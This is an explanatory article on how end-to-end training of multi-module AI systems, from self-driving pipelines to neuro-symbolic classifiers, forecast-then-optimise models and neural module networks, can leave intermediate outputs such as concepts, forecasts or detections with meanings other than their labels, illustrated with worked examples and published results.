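# What intermediate outputs mean when a multi-stage AI system is trained end to end

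## Systems of several modules and how they are trained

Many AI systems are chains of modules, parts that each have their own input, output and assigned job. An intermediate output is whatever one module passes to the next, such as a number, a label, an image mask, a text or a vector. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) already described document readers in which one module finds the relevant field on a page, another cuts it into candidate characters, another classifies each character, and a last one uses a grammar to pick the most plausible reading. Newer systems connect language models, search engines and code interpreters. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) represents every module of such a system as $Y_i = f_i(X_i; \Theta_i)$, where $X_i$ is the input, $Y_i$ is the output, and $\Theta_i$ is everything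 adjustable, whether numerical weights or the wording of a prompt.

Designers usually intend an intermediate output to have a particular meaning. For example, a number labelled "pedestrian" should be high when a pedestrian is present and low otherwise. Whether it behaves that way after training depends a good deal on whether the designers train the modules separately or together.

### A chain of three modules

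A simple self-driving car might have a detector, a planner and a controller. The detector receives camera images and outputs a list of objects, each with a class and a three-dimensional box around it. The planner receives that list and outputs a path and a target speed, which the controller turns into steering, throttle and brake. Real systems have more modules. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Stanley, the car that won a US race for driverless vehicles in 2005, ran about thirty.

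The boxes leave out much of the scene. Tampuu and colleagues point out that later modules cannot recover what is missing, and that the detector's uncertainty often isn't passed on either. Their example is a ball rolling into the road. On a residential street a child may follow it, so the car should slow down, while on a motorway sharp braking may be the greater danger. A modular system handles this only if the perception engineers have put "ball" on the list of detectable objects and the control engineers have weighted it differently for each setting. In return, the designers get a way to trace faults. If the car fails to stop, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was on the list of boxes, though this works only as long as the boxes mean what their labels say.

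### Three ways to train it

In separate training, each module learns its own task from its own labels, and the designers join the modules afterwards. People draw boxes on images for the detector, and the planner learns from correct boxes, so it doesn't receive the detector's mistaken ones until the system is assembled. In sequential training, the designers train the detector, freeze it, and then train the planner on the boxes the detector produces. The planner can adapt to the detector's typical output, but the frozen detector can't adapt to the planner. In joint training, the designers adjust all the modules together to lower the overall loss, a single number that measures how far the system's final result is from the desired one. This is end-to-end training, and it can also include losses on single modules.

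Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared the three on a two-module system. The module $g$ maps an image $x$ to a set of concepts $c$ with human names, such as wing colour, and the module $f$ maps those concepts to the answer $y$, such as the bird's species. With $L_C$ for the loss on concepts and $L_Y$ for the loss on answers, summed over the training examples, the regimes are:

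- separate (Koh and colleagues' term is "independent"): $g$ minimises $L_C(g(x), c)$, and $f$ minimises $L_Y(f(c), y)$ on the true concepts;
- sequential: $g$ is the same, and $f$ minimises $L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$ on the predicted concepts;
- joint: $f$ and $g$ together minimise $L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)$.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the labels in the middle count. As it goes to zero, only the overall loss remains, and as it grows without limit, joint training approaches the sequential kind. The test results of Koh and colleagues on bird photographs and on knee x-rays, where the system grades arthritis, were:

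| Training | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts | Error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Overall loss only | 17.5% | 9.3% | 0.441 |

(The concept error in the last row comes from a simple classifier that the researchers fitted afterwards to the network's internal activity.) Using concept labels lowered accuracy on the bird task but not on the knee task, and joint training recovered most of the loss on birds. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar trade-off, in which separate training keeps concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse, because the second module learns on clean concepts and then has to work with noisy ones.

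### How an error at the end reaches the first module

Joint training needs a way to tell how the detector's weights should change when the car brakes too late. The chain rule of calculus supplies one. Write $z_1 = f_1(x;\theta_1)$ for the detector's output, $z_2 = f_2(z_1;\theta_2)$ for the planner's, $y = f_3(z_2;\theta_3)$ for the controller's, and $L$ for the overall loss. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_2}\cdot\frac{\partial z_2}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial \theta_1}.$$

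The left-hand side is the detector's gradient, which gives the rate at which the overall loss changes with each of the detector's weights. The computation runs backwards from the loss, multiplying by one module's derivatives at a time. LeCun and colleagues described this procedure for a cascade of modules, which requires each module to be continuous and, almost everywhere, differentiable in both its weights and its inputs.

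A toy case with one number per stage shows what the signal contains. Suppose the detector outputs $p = 0.3$, labelled "probability of a pedestrian ahead". The planner sets the speed to $v = 10(1-p)$, which is 7 metres per second, and the controller reaches exactly that speed. The target is the speed of a recorded human driver, 2 metres per second. With the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(v-2)^2$, the derivative of $L$ with respect to $v$ is 5 and the derivative of $v$ with respect to $p$ is $-10$, so the derivative of $L$ with respect to $p$ is their product, $-50$. Because this is negative, raising $p$ lowers the loss, and the training step changes the detector's weights to raise $p$ on this image.

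The derivative of the final loss would be $-50$ whether the human was driving slowly because of a pedestrian, a red light or a speed bump. Training pushes the detector to change in whatever way lowers the final loss, and raising $p$ at speed bumps does that. (Showing that the overall loss leaves meanings open in general, and not just in toy cases, takes a proof.) Suppose there was no pedestrian and the designers add a loss on the label, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(p-0)^2$. Its derivative is $0.3\lambda$, which pulls $p$ back down, but it outweighs the other term only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 167. The exact threshold depends on the units, but the two terms conflict whatever the units are.

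### When text or a discrete choice blocks the gradient

The product above is defined only if every factor exists. Suppose the planner passes on the words "slow down" or "keep going". A tiny change in its weights does not change the chosen words, so the derivative is zero, except at the point where the words switch, where the derivative does not exist. Lee and colleagues treat this as the basic difficulty with systems built from language models and tools, since ordinary backpropagation, the backward computation just described, does not apply to them.

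Reinforcement learning gets around the obstacle by trial. The module draws its output $z$ at random from a distribution $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, the whole system runs to the end, and the final result receives a score $R$, the outcome reward. Training then makes the choices that preceded high scores more probable. In its simplest form the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big].$$

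The right-hand side contains no derivative of any later module, so those modules can be search engines, compilers or other companies' models. But an outcome reward carries less information than a gradient. A gradient gives a direction for each component of the intermediate output, whereas an outcome reward is a single number for the entire run, applied to every choice in it. If the planner writes a false reason for braking and braking happens to be right, the update makes the false reason more likely too.

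Getting that one number also requires running the whole system. *Optimas* (2025) gives this as a reason to learn local rewards, which score a single module's output and should rise and fall with the score of the whole system. Other methods replace the number with text. In TextGrad, as Lee and colleagues describe it, one language model criticises the final output, another turns the criticism into suggestions for each module, and another rewrites the modules' prompts. SiriuS, also in their survey, keeps the intermediate dialogue from runs that ended well and fine-tunes each language model on its own part of it. These methods work very differently, but the signal still starts from the system's final performance, so the intermediate outputs go unchecked unless someone adds a check on them.

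### Why designers train end to end anyway

Labels for middle steps are expensive, and sometimes nobody can say what the right label would be. LeCun and colleagues had this problem when they needed examples of badly cut characters, because it was unclear whether the right half of a cut-up 4 should be labeled as a 1 or as no character. Training on whole words avoids the problem, because only the word needs a label. In driving, recordings of human drivers supply the steering and braking without extra labeling, and the system may also learn to use cues that no one thought to list. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night that can be detected from its headlights reflecting off other objects.

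With end-to-end training, modules can also compensate for each other's errors. In a pipeline of separate modules, errors carry over from one module to the next, and *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) concludes that modular driving pipelines still have no practical remedy for this build-up that also runs in real time. LeCun and colleagues first trained a handwriting recogniser on single characters and then trained the whole system on words. The second step cut the share of words misread without a dictionary from 38% to 26% in one version and from 22.5% to 17% in another.

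*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) reports a more drastic case from robotics, in which a robot had to push a block into a shape-sorting cube. The robot never succeeded when the vision module was trained in advance to estimate the target's position and the controller worked from that estimate. When the system was trained end to end, it succeeded in 96.3% of 27 trials. The position estimates were accurate to about a centimetre, but many of the tasks allowed errors of only a few millimetres. End-to-end training also changed the output of the vision layers, which now tracked a distinctly different set of points in the image, with more of them on objects that mattered for the task.

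Improving one module can make the whole system worse. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) fed the output of a model that estimates depth from stereo images into a car detector. When they reduced the depth model's error from 1.28 to 1.21, the detector's average precision fell from 39.91 to 38.75, even after they retrained the detector. This is probably because the new depth model was more accurate on nearby points but less accurate on distant ones, and most cars are far away. Training the depth model with a signal from the detector might have corrected this, but Wu and colleagues list reasons why large systems often can't be trained this way: a cloud provider owns some of the models, some need retraining every few hours and others hardly ever, and one upstream model may feed hundreds of others with conflicting needs.

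Recent comparisons mostly favour joint training. In *Behavior-Grounded Lane Representation Learning for Multi-Task Traffic Digital Twins* (2026), a system for spotting traffic anomalies levelled off near 81% accuracy with its first module frozen and reached about 97% when trained jointly. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) found a smaller advantage, with an average precision of 0.52 against 0.49. *CARE-Drive* (2026) found the opposite after adding two modules to a driving network, one to correct position and one to correct heading. The driving score was 88.8 when the modules were trained in turns, 86.5 without them, and 85.7 when they were trained together.

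### Stacks that failed to learn

The best-known warning against joint training is *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017). Glasmachers built a tiny module with 94 weights to reproduce whichever of ten symbols it received, after passing it through four hidden units. One module learns this easily. He then stacked several, all starting from random weights, and trained the stack to reproduce the symbol at the final output. Each added module multiplied the training time by roughly ten. With five modules, eight of ten runs failed to solve the task within a billion gradient computations.

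He also put these modules on top of an ordinary classifier of handwritten digits, which was about 99.3% accurate by itself. With two added modules, only three of ten runs learned to recognise all the digit classes, and with four, the system learned nothing. The system with four modules still failed when it started from a well-trained digit classifier. The chain rule explains this, because the training signal for each module is multiplied by the derivatives of all the modules above it. While those modules are still random, the product gives little useful direction.

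In another experiment, the two modules depended on each other through the task. One learned to predict the effects of a simulated robot's moves, and the other used those predictions to plan five moves towards a goal. When the modules were trained together, they succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot ended up turning on the spot, which avoided penalties. Each module learned without trouble on its own, and training the predictor before the planner solved the problem.

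*To Ensemble or Not Ensemble* (Webb, Reynolds and colleagues, 2019) followed this up with groups of networks whose outputs were averaged. Joint training helped when the networks were very small, but with four large networks it raised the error from 17.8% to 22.1%. When the networks were large, one generally came to perform well while the rest stayed poor.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Glasmachers himself called his examples contrived, and both the handwriting system and the robot above had a round of separate training before joint training. Systems built from language models likewise start from modules that already work. His point that a system's structure only suggests the roles the designer intended for the modules is more relevant today. He wrote that nothing forces a module to learn its role, and that it is hard to check whether it has.

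### Three questions in place of one

Part of the difficulty is that "is this module interpretable?" runs together three questions:

- Is the output correct under its label?
- Does the later module act on it?
- Does it carry anything more?

One can check whether a module's outputs are correct by comparing them with labels on new examples, as Koh and colleagues did for concepts. They caution that a skewed test set can make a module that relies on coincidences in the data look more accurate than it is. A module is faithful if its outputs match the labels case by case.

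An intermediate output can be correct and still have no effect on the final result. To test for this, one changes the output by hand, which is called an intervention, and checks whether the final result changes. Koh and colleagues describe networks that predict concepts and the answer along two parallel branches from the same image. Editing the concepts in such a network doesn't change the answer, however accurate the concepts are, because the answer isn't computed from them. Their network of this type had the lowest error rate on bird species of any they tested, 16.2%. If the later module receives both the concepts and the raw image, editing the concepts has some effect, but the image still provides a path around them, called a bypass.

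Extra content, or leakage, is the hardest of the three to see, because an output can be correct as labeled and still carry other information. The jointly trained bird system passes on each concept as a graded score rather than a yes or no, so two birds can both count as having black wings and still get scores that differ in a way that reveals the species. Compared with sequential training, joint training improved concept predictions by only 0.3 percentage points and species predictions by 4.4. Better concept predictions may explain some of the species gain, but probably not all of it.

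## Why the overall loss does not settle what an output means

Training can succeed completely, with unlimited data and a perfect final score, and still leave an intermediate output with the wrong meaning. A detector that raises its pedestrian score at speed bumps might only need more data or a longer training run, but these won't always fix such an error. How the wrong meaning arises depends on whether the output goes to another module that is learning at the same time, a fixed set of rules, or an optimiser that turns forecasts into decisions.

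### When the later module learns too

Suppose one module outputs the distance $z$ to the nearest obstacle in metres, and the next module brakes if $z$ is below 10. Now change the first module to output $-z/5$ and the second to brake if its input is above $-2$. For an obstacle 6 metres away, the first module outputs $-1.2$ and the car brakes. For one 25 metres away, it outputs $-5$ and the car does not brake. Since $-z/5$ is above $-2$ exactly when $z$ is below 10, both versions brake in the same situations, and any loss computed from the braking is the same for both.

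The general argument is short. Let $f_1$ be the module that produces the intermediate output and $f_2$ the module that receives it. Let $r$ be any invertible function, which means that some other function $r^{-1}$ undoes it. Then for every input $x$,

$$f_2\big(r^{-1}(r(f_1(x)))\big) = f_2(f_1(x)).$$

If the first module applies an invertible function $r$ to its output and the second begins by applying $r^{-1}$, the overall loss stays the same on all data. As long as both modules are flexible enough to make this change, no amount of data favours the version with the intended meaning.

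Neural networks don't need much flexibility for this. Most modules start by multiplying their input by a matrix of weights $W$. If the earlier module sends $Az$ instead of $z$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, the later module gets the same result by using $WA^{-1}$ in place of $W$. Two outputs labelled "pedestrian" and "red light" could turn into their sum and their difference, and the later module could recover the originals with a little arithmetic. With 100 outputs, $A$ has 10,000 entries that can vary, and only one choice of $A$ keeps every label correct. (Designers often squash each output into the range from 0 to 1. This rules out most of the mixtures, but two outputs can still trade places.)

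An engineer would notice a distance of $-1.2$ metres. But the first module could also report $z^2/10$, which is always positive and is below 10 exactly when $z$ is. It would give 3.6 metres for the obstacle at 6 metres and 62.5 for the one at 25, and the braking module wouldn't have to change. The recoding doesn't have to be invertible either. The braking module's decision depends only on whether the obstacle is closer than 10 metres, so the first module could report 5 for every obstacle closer than that and 50 for all others.

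Koh and colleagues had to fit a separate classifier to find bird concepts in the network they had trained on the overall loss alone, because nothing in that training had tied a particular number to a particular concept.

Researchers face a similar difficulty when they try to infer what a decision-maker wants from its behaviour. They see only the behaviour, which depends on both the decision-maker's values and how it plans. According to *Inverse Decision Modeling* (2023), if the planner could be any differentiable function, there is a "no free lunch" result, because behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the values from the planning. With the more restricted planners that people normally assume, constraints such as fixing the scale and the zero point are usually enough to recover meaningful values. This suggests restricting the later module, and the strictest restriction is not to let it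 learn.

### When the later module follows fixed rules

In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network turns an image into concepts, and logical rules written by people turn the concepts into an answer. Using names like "pedestrian" in the rules doesn't guarantee that the network's concepts match those names. The rules do prevent some recodings, because they are fixed and can't adapt to undo them. But rules often give the same answer for several combinations of concepts, and the network can confuse those combinations without increasing the loss.

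The exact condition appears in an overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. Let $f$ be the concept module and $\beta$ the rules, and let $f^*$ and $\beta^*$ be the correct versions of each. Training reaches the best possible score if and only if

$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta^*(f^*(x))$$

for essentially every input $x$ that occurs. The condition compares the two chains as wholes, and there is no separate requirement that $f$ equal $f^*$. Suppose the rules give the same answer for the concept descriptions $p$ and $p'$. Then $f$ can output $p'$ on every image where $p$ is correct, and the equation still holds. The correct concept module is always one of the best solutions, but it may have a lot of company. The result assumes an unlimited supply of data, so collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

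A wrong assignment of meanings that still gives correct final answers is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the shortcuts in a given task. They assume that the image settles which concepts are present and that the concepts settle the answer. Write $g$ for the true concepts in a scene and $\alpha(g)$ for the concepts the module reports. The number of deterministic shortcuts, in which the same true concepts always lead to the same report, is

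$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\big[\beta^*(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the data}\big] - 1.$$

The bracket equals 1 if the map $\alpha$ keeps every answer right and 0 if it doesn't. So the formula goes through every map the module could learn, counts the ones that never cause a wrong answer, and subtracts one for the correct map. (The 2023 formula leaves the correct map in the count, and the 2026 overview takes it out.)

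### Counting shortcuts in a small case

The smallest useful example has two concepts, each a bit, and the XOR rule, which returns 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A module that receives both bits at once can output any of the four possible pairs for each of the four input pairs, so there are $4^4 = 256$ possible maps.

| True bits | Answer | Reports that keep the answer right | Shortcut A | Shortcut B |
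|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 or 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Each row allows two reports, so $2^4 = 16$ maps keep every answer right. One is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. In shortcut A, the first bit is always 0 and the second bit is the final answer, so the concept module computes the XOR itself and the rule returns the second bit unchanged. In shortcut B, both bits have the opposite of their intended meaning.

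The number of shortcuts drops to one if the module has to process each bit separately. Each bit can then stay as it is, flip, always become 0, or always become 1. The constant maps lose information that the answer depends on, and flipping only one of the two bits makes every answer wrong. That leaves the correct map and shortcut B, which flips both bits.

The number of mappings that give correct answers grows very quickly in larger tasks. If $M$ combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, a module can map each of them to any of the $M$, which multiplies the count by $M^M$. For example, ten pairs of digits add up to 9, so a module that reads both digits at once can map those pairs in $10^{10}$ ways and still get the sum right.

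### Digits and pedestrians

In the standard demonstration, the system receives images of two handwritten digits and has to give their sum, which is the only label. A toy version from the 2026 overview has two training examples: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. A module that reads each image separately could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The sums would be $3+6=9$ and $1+4=5$, both correct, although every digit is wrong. There are ten ways to split 9 into two digits and six ways to split 5, so 60 readings fit the data and 59 of them are shortcuts.

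More examples would fix that case, but not one in which a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Both concepts lead to the same action, so the concept module can output "red light" whenever there is a pedestrian and the car will still stop every time. Marconato and colleagues point out that this shortcut remains possible even if the training set contains every combination of lights and pedestrians. With only these two concepts, three combinations mean "stop" and one means "go", so the formula above gives $3^3 \times 1 = 27$ maps that keep the car's behaviour correct, 26 of which are shortcuts.

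The car drives just as well with the shortcut as without it, but the shortcut can become dangerous when someone reuses the concept module in another system. Suppose a company puts the module in an autonomous ambulance and adds a sensible rule that the ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency. If the module reports a pedestrian as a red light during an emergency, the ambulance drives on and could kill someone, even though the module never caused a mistake in the car.

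Other failures are harder to notice. If the car stops for a pedestrian and an engineer asks why, the explanation will mention a red light that isn't there. If someone tries to prove mathematically that the car always stops for pedestrians, the proof will be about whatever the "pedestrian" output responds to, which may not be pedestrians. According to the overview, people who only need accurate answers that obey the rules can ignore these problems.

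A module can also mix shortcuts. Given a pedestrian, it might divide its probability between "pedestrian only" and "red light only". The car stops either way, so the mixture needn't make the final answer any less certain. But according to a theorem in the overview, if a task has no deterministic shortcuts, a perfectly trained system has no mixed ones either and finds the correct concepts, so the overall loss does settle the meaning. The theorem requires that dividing probability between concepts with different answers makes the system less confident in its answer, which is true of the common systems based on probabilistic logic.

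### Forecasts that feed an optimiser

Something similar happens when the intermediate output is a forecast. A delivery company might forecast travel times for a route planner, or a battery operator might forecast electricity prices for a program that decides when to charge. Designers usually train the forecaster to be accurate, but in decision-focused learning they train it on the quality of the decisions that follow.

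Let $c$ be the true costs, $\hat c$ the forecast costs and $w^*(\hat c)$ the decision that would be cheapest if the forecast were right. The decision loss, also called regret, is

$$\ell(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c),$$

which is the true cost of the chosen decision minus the true cost of the best one. Suppose there are two routes, which really take 20 and 30 minutes:

| Forecast in minutes | Route chosen | Minutes lost | Squared forecast error |
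|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | first | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | first | 0 | 1,053 |
| 26 and 25 | second | 10 | 61 |

The forecast of 2 and 3 minutes is absurd, but it has zero loss. Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, prove the general version for decisions with a linear objective. Multiplying every forecast by the same positive number never changes which decision looks best, so $\ell(\alpha \hat c, c) = \ell(\hat c, c)$ for any $\alpha > 0$. With two routes, the forecast can vary even more, because any forecast that puts the first route below the second has zero loss. Like the traffic rules, the planner is a fixed module that gives the same answer for many inputs, but here infinitely many of those inputs are wrong.

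The decision loss is also hard to train on because, like a planner's choice between two phrases, it changes only in jumps. It stays at 0 or 10 minutes except where the two forecasts cross, so it gives no useful gradient. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute, which then affects what forecasts the system learns. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example. When the first option is better, the substitute loss is the first forecast minus the second, so training pushes the first towards minus infinity and the second towards plus infinity. The system correctly picks the option with the lower forecast, but the forecasts no longer describe anything.

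In smoother problems one can see exactly which errors go uncorrected. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, study problems with a strictly convex objective, near a solution where the same constraints stay binding. There the gradient of the decision loss is

$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\ell = P(\hat c - c),$$

where $\hat c - c$ is the forecast error and $P$ is a matrix that rescales the error and removes every part of it that the constraints prevent from affecting the decision. Suppose an investor has to split a fixed sum between two assets, with an equal quadratic penalty on each holding. Then $P$ subtracts the average error from both forecasts. If the errors are 3 and 1, training receives 1 and $-1$ and makes a correction. If both errors are 3, it receives 0 and 0, and the forecasts stay wrong by the same amount forever.

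In *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret*, Mukherjee and Panda (2026) found nearly this situation in the Indian electricity market. A battery makes money by charging when power is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, and in their set-up it ends each day at the charge it started with. Adding the same amount to all the day's prices therefore makes almost no difference to the best schedule, and matters only because the battery loses some energy on each round trip. Decision-focused training corrects the general price level only weakly. After 150 training steps the level was off by about 2,450 rupees per megawatt-hour, roughly a quarter of the legal maximum price, and after 5,000 steps it was off by about 430.

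An error like this is harmless until something else in the system changes. Mukherjee and Panda consider an operator who caps every forecast at the legal maximum price, which seems sensible because real prices can't go higher. Suppose the real prices in two periods are 5 and 10, the forecasts are 7 and 14, the maximum is 10, and trading costs 4. With the original forecasts, the expected gain of 7 exceeds the trading cost, so the battery buys and sells and earns $10 - 5 - 4 = 1$. With the cap, the forecasts are 7 and 10, and the expected gain of 3 doesn't cover the trading cost, so the battery does nothing and earns 0. The cap reduces the mean squared error from 10 to 2 but eliminates the profit. Like the ambulance rule, it makes the system depend on a part of the forecast's meaning that training had not determined.

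### Does decision training beat accurate forecasting?

There would be little reason to accept forecasts that have lost their meaning if end-to-end training didn't improve decisions. The case for it is clearest when the forecasting model is too simple to match the world. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) gives an example with two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and one whose cost depends on conditions such as the weather. The straight line that best fits the cost data puts the switch between routes at about 4 on the weather scale, when it should be at about 1. A line that fits the data much worse puts the switch in the right place.

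Shah and colleagues measured an extreme case of this. They trained a linear model to predict values that followed a cubic curve, then picked the item with the highest prediction out of 50. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice scores 1, the model scored $-0.95$ when trained on squared error and 0.83 with decision-focused training.

Results on more realistic problems are mixed. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) compared training for accuracy with training for decisions by measuring regret, where 0 is the best possible decision. When dividing an advertising budget between websites, regret was 0.425 with training for accuracy and 0.163 with training for decisions, though the results varied a lot between runs. When choosing a portfolio of shares, the two were practically equal, at 0.515 and 0.517. During training on the advertising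 problem, the gradients of the two losses usually conflicted, and the gradient of the forecast loss was typically 10 to 1,000 times larger. A method that combined the two gradients after adjusting for their size gave the best results on both problems.

In the battery study, a plain average of three statistical forecasts earned more than any of the five decision-focused variants over 1,158 days of market data that the models hadn't seen in training. It beat the best variant by only about 0.7% of what a trader who knew the prices in advance would earn. Mukherjee and Panda say that this result applies to the variants they tested and not to decision-focused training as a whole.

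There is a theoretical reason to expect such results. When costs are linear, a forecaster that gives the true expected costs also gives the best decisions, so accuracy and decision quality don't have to conflict. Wan and Liu cite earlier work showing that if the model can represent the truth, training on squared error can learn good decisions faster. Decision-focused training helps mainly when the model can't get everything right and training has to trade some errors for others, but the intermediate outputs should then no longer be treated as minutes or rupees.

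### What limits the freedom in practice

Most of the theory of shortcuts assumes that the concept module can learn any function, but real modules can't. In the XOR example, processing each bit separately cut the number of shortcuts from 15 to 1. With the car, the same restriction would leave none. If the "pedestrian" output depends only on pedestrians and the "red light" output depends only on red lights, both must be correct for the car to always do the right thing. This restriction is hard to build, though. Two digits can arrive as separate images, whereas a pedestrian and a traffic light appear in the same camera frame, and a network that sees the whole frame can use either one for either output.

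Training data that covers enough cases can also settle what an output means, if the rules allow it. In the digit task, adding an example of two 4s labeled 8 forces the module to read 4 correctly, and the first example then forces it to read 5 correctly. This reduces the shortcuts from 59 to 5, all of which misread the 2 and the 3. If the training set includes every digit paired with itself, no shortcut is left for a module that reads each image separately. A module that reads both images together could still swap the two digits, since their order doesn't affect the sum. For the car, complete coverage removes no shortcuts, because they come from the rule.

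The effect of pretraining is harder to assess. Modules' outputs usually have a sensible meaning when end-to-end training starts, and they may keep it. A system with two weights shows when they do. The first module receives a distance $x$ and outputs $ax$, the second multiplies this by $b$, and the correct final result is $6x$. The intermediate output is meant to be the distance itself, so $a$ should be 1. But the overall loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-6)^2x^2$, which is zero whenever $ab = 6$, even if $a$ is not 1.

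Gradient descent changes $a$ in proportion to $b$, and $b$ in proportion to $a$, with the same factor. With very small steps, this keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant throughout training. If both modules start at 1, so that the first is already perfect and the second is untrained, they both end at about 2.45. The first module's output loses its meaning because the module changes to compensate for the second one's error. If the second module starts at 5, which is nearly right, $a$ ends at about 1.19. If it starts at 6, the loss is already zero and neither module changes. So pretraining a module protects the meaning of its output to the extent that the modules around it are pretrained too, and minimizing the loss does not bring $a$ back to 1 once it has drifted.

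Real networks are more complicated than two weights, but the block-sorting robot's vision layers drifted in a similar way, even though they had first been trained separately.

It is hard to say how often shortcuts occur outside the laboratory, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 overview, which lists many neuro-symbolic benchmarks on which ordinary training produced them. Researchers designed some of these benchmarks specifically to study shortcuts, so shortcuts are probably less common elsewhere. But in their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts even with large, unbiased data sets, and shortcuts also appeared in early neuro-symbolic work, years before anyone had a formal theory of them. In most deployed systems nobody would know if there was a shortcut, because final accuracy looks the same either way and finding one takes concept labels or some other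 check on the intermediate outputs.

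## Modules that take over each other's work

Neural module networks answer a question by running several small trained modules in sequence, each with a named job. Earlier researchers had mostly judged whether the modules did those jobs by looking at a few examples. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin et al., 2020) measured this systematically for the first time and found that a network can answer most questions correctly while one module does another's work.

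### From a question to a program

A neural module network has a parser, which turns a question into a program, and an executor, which runs the program on an image or a text. For example, "How many black dogs are there?" becomes `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`. An object detector first proposes boxes around the things in the image. The program then runs from the inside out, starting with `find`, which gives each box a probability of containing a dog. Next, `filter` keeps the black dogs, and `count` turns the remaining probabilities into a number. The same `find` module also looks for cars or llamas when given a different word.

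According to *Visual question answering* (2025), a survey of systems that answer questions about images, designers couldn't train the original 2016 version end to end because it wrote the program in one stage and ran it in another. Later versions solved this problem with reinforcement learning. Much of the design's appeal was that the program and its intermediate outputs seemed to explain the answer step by step, although training normally uses only the final answer.

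### When "find" does the filtering

Suppose an image shows two black dogs and a brown one. For each box $i$, `find` outputs a probability $p_i$, `filter` multiplies it by a score $s_i$ of its own, and a simple counter adds up the products:

$$n = \sum_i p_i s_i.$$

| Object | Intended `find` | Intended `filter` score | Shifted `find` | Shifted `filter` score | Product in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
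| First black dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second black dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Brown dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both versions count two black dogs, so the overall loss is the same. In the shifted version, `find` returns only the black dogs, so `filter` removes nothing.

The shift would cause errors if `find` behaved the same way in every question. "How many dogs are there?" runs `count(find[dogs])`, and the shifted version would return two instead of three. Training on both questions should therefore move the filtering back into `filter`, but only if `find` receives no information about which question is being asked.

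Subramanian and colleagues describe a network that correctly labels the sentence "All the dogs are black" as false even though its `find` module misses one of the two dogs in the picture. Someone reading the program would expect `find[dogs]` to return both.

### Scoring each module

For images, Subramanian and colleagues used sentences that are each true or false of a pair of photographs, and for text, they used questions about passages such as football reports. They collected the correct output of each step for 536 image examples and 215 text examples. When they scored the modules, they gave the network the correct programs so that the parser's mistakes wouldn't count against the modules.

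On images, a module selects a box if it assigns the box a probability above 0.5. A selected box is correct if the area it shares with a box drawn by an annotator is more than half of the area the two cover together. Precision is the share of selected boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated boxes that the module found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. The final score averages F1 over the examples. The best possible score is 0.89, because the object detector sometimes proposes no box that fits.

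| Image network | Accuracy | Faithfulness F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counter | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counter that only adds | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Restricted counter, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Restricted counter, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Restricted counter, isolated words, pretrained modules | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The version with the flexible counter was almost as accurate as a comparable network without modules, which had an accuracy of 71.7%. However, when Subramanian and colleagues pooled all the examples, only about 7% of the boxes selected by the flexible version's modules were correct. The most faithful version was 2.5 percentage points less accurate than the flexible one.

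The exact scores depend on the scoring rule. If a selected box counts as wrong only when it touches no annotated box, the lowest and highest scores in the table rise to 0.25 and 0.62. The most faithful version scored well above the one with the flexible counter under every rule tested.

A low score doesn't prove that work has moved to another module, since some objects are hard to recognise. In the most faithful version, `find` scored 0.71 on dogs but only 0.05 on safety pins.

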